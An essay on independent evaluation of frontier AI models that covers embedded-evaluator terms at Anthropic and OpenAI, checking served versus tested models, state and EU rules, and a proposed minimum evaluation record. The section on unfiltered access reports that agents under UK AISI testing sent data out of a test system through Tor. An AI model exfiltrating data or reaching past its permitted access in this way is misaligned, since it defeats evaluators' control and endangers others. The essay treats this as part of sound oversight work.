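Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started working with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

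OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four groups with which it signed agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give the terms for one of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
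| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

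Both groups can explain publicly how redactions affect their reports, which helps readers distinguish questions the evaluators answered from ones they could not investigate. Under a further restriction, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

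Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the published terms, since employees don't normally work from a list of agreed claims. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it may widen access later.

Evaluators with inside access could check much more easily which version the public is using. They could compare hashes of the tested weights, system prompt and filters with those in the company's deployment records. This would take far less work than a statistical test of thousands of answers, and it could reveal that a small share of traffic is sent to a different version, which such a test would miss. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for this. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to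 show whether the public product matches the tested model.

Evaluators who are given access are not necessarily independent. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and that those in the lowest need the company's permission to publish. Readers of a favourable report from that tier can't tell whether Anthropic held back an unfavourable one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also paying for an assessment by Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

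Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If only six people can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust them, but a second team can check the results of a repeatable test.

### What the rules require

Current rules require companies to document their evaluations more than they require anyone to verify them. The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice contains the reproducibility requirement mentioned earlier. It also calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access, but does not settle what level of access is appropriate.

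A company that has signed the code must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities change materially after release, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. A large increase in the default reasoning effort could therefore be a material change even if the weights stay the same. But the company is the first to judge whether a change is material, and the code gives outsiders no way to confirm that the public service runs the version described in the report.

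California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Illinois' SB 315 has a similar trigger, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. New weights with much stronger abilities would presumably qualify under either law. It is less clear whether a weaker filter, a different fallback model or a compressed copy would, although each can change what users receive.

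Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, explains that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

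However, the audit is about compliance. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as compliance with the law's obligations and the developer's internal controls. Neither account mentions a duty to repeat a safety test or to check which version the public is using. If a developer commits to such checks in its framework, the auditor can ask whether it carried them out. If it doesn't, it could pass the audit without anyone having compared the model that was tested with the one being served.

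The law also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, to make claims about models easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The summaries would help much more if they identified the exact model version and settings tested. If they gave only a product name and a score, software could collect the claims but not check them.

In the United States, NIST is developing voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations that aims to support their "validity, transparency, and reproducibility". During the public consultation, researchers submitted Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which included their findings on the reliability of agents. A regulator could make such guidance much stronger by requiring developers to state which practices they followed and which they did not.

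### A minimum evaluation record

A later tester needs enough information to repeat a result and to recognise when it no longer applies. The table shows a possible minimum record for an invented model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Dated snapshot name; hash of the weights, published before the test |
| Served configuration | 8-bit weights, temperature 1, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, system prompt 14, filter 3 on, no fallback model |
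| Access | Public API with an ordinary account, 3 to 10 September |
| Prompts and answers | Exact text of both, stored in full |
| Draws | 500 prompts, ten answers each; number fixed in advance; no other runs |
| Seeds | 1 to 5,000, with software version and GPU type |
| Judge | Snapshot name, instructions and settings; people checked 200 labels |
| Result | 150 harmful answers in 5,000 (3.0%); 95% interval for these prompts 2.6% to 3.4% |
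| Agreement | A repeat agrees if equivalence holds within 1 percentage point |
| Re-test | After any change to the configuration, and otherwise every month |

Someone testing a hosted model may have to write "not available" beside the hash, the seeds or the GPU type. Those entries are still useful because they show that readers can't tell from the record which weights produced the answers.

A rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A result of 29.2% could come from 14 attacks in 48 runs, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 43%, or from 292 in 1,000, with an interval of about 26% to 32%. UK AISI reports the number of runs and the token limit for each model in its charts of simulated network attacks, which many evaluations leave out. The charts also show the range between the best and worst run, which tends to widen as runs are added. If results follow a normal distribution, the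 average range is about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.1 with 10. The ranges of two models are therefore not comparable when the models had different numbers of runs.

The record should also explain why the tester stopped testing. UK AISI offers a tool called optstop that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. This saves computation, and others can inspect the rule. A developer who stopped when the failure rate looked good would underestimate it, and a reader who saw only the final count could not tell that this had happened.

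After a small edit to the system prompt, a developer could skip the full test, resend a few hundred of the original prompts and compare each new label with the earlier label for the same prompt. New weights, new tools or a weaker filter should require the full test, with some fresh prompts in case the developer has trained on the old ones. The developer should set these rules before release, since it is easy to avoid an inconvenient test afterwards by deciding that the change was too small to require it.

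### Cost, secrecy and slower repairs

Developers' objection to the cost of testing is weak for simple tests and stronger for tests of agents. At $10 per million tokens, the 5,000 answers in the example would cost $25 if each had 500 tokens. Ten attempts at a simulated network attack, with 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000. The earlier comparison of two checkpoints needed 40 to 50 attempts per version, which would cost up to $50,000 per version. Monthly re-tests are cheap for refusals, but for long attacks it makes more sense to re-test only after major changes.

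Staff time can cost more than tokens. Anthropic has said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. In a comment under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who appears to have worked on the arrangement says it was hard to keep a model running for outsiders, with the right access controls, while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. A fixed snapshot on the ordinary public interface would avoid much of this work, though it would not let outsiders test without filters. For earlier access, the same commenter proposes that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it.

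Developers have good reason not to publish everything. The exact threshold of a filter could help an attacker, and a published set of test prompts soon becomes useless if developers train on it. A developer can instead give the full record to an auditor and publish hashes in place of the secret parts. If a secret entry is short, such as a temperature, the developer should add a secret random number before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash every plausible value and see which one matches.

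Unfiltered access carries a more serious risk. In July 2026, UK AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents under test had live internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. OpenAI counts 19 events in UK AISI's tests, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. Developers can reasonably require strong security from outsiders who test without filters, but that doesn't justify refusing ordinary testers a fixed version with the filters on.

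The objection about slower repairs is the most convincing, as the GPT-4o episode showed. The rules can meet it by letting the provider release an urgent repair at once if it records the change, tells auditors the same day and finishes re-testing within a fixed period, perhaps a week. Until then, the provider would have to mark the old result as out of date.
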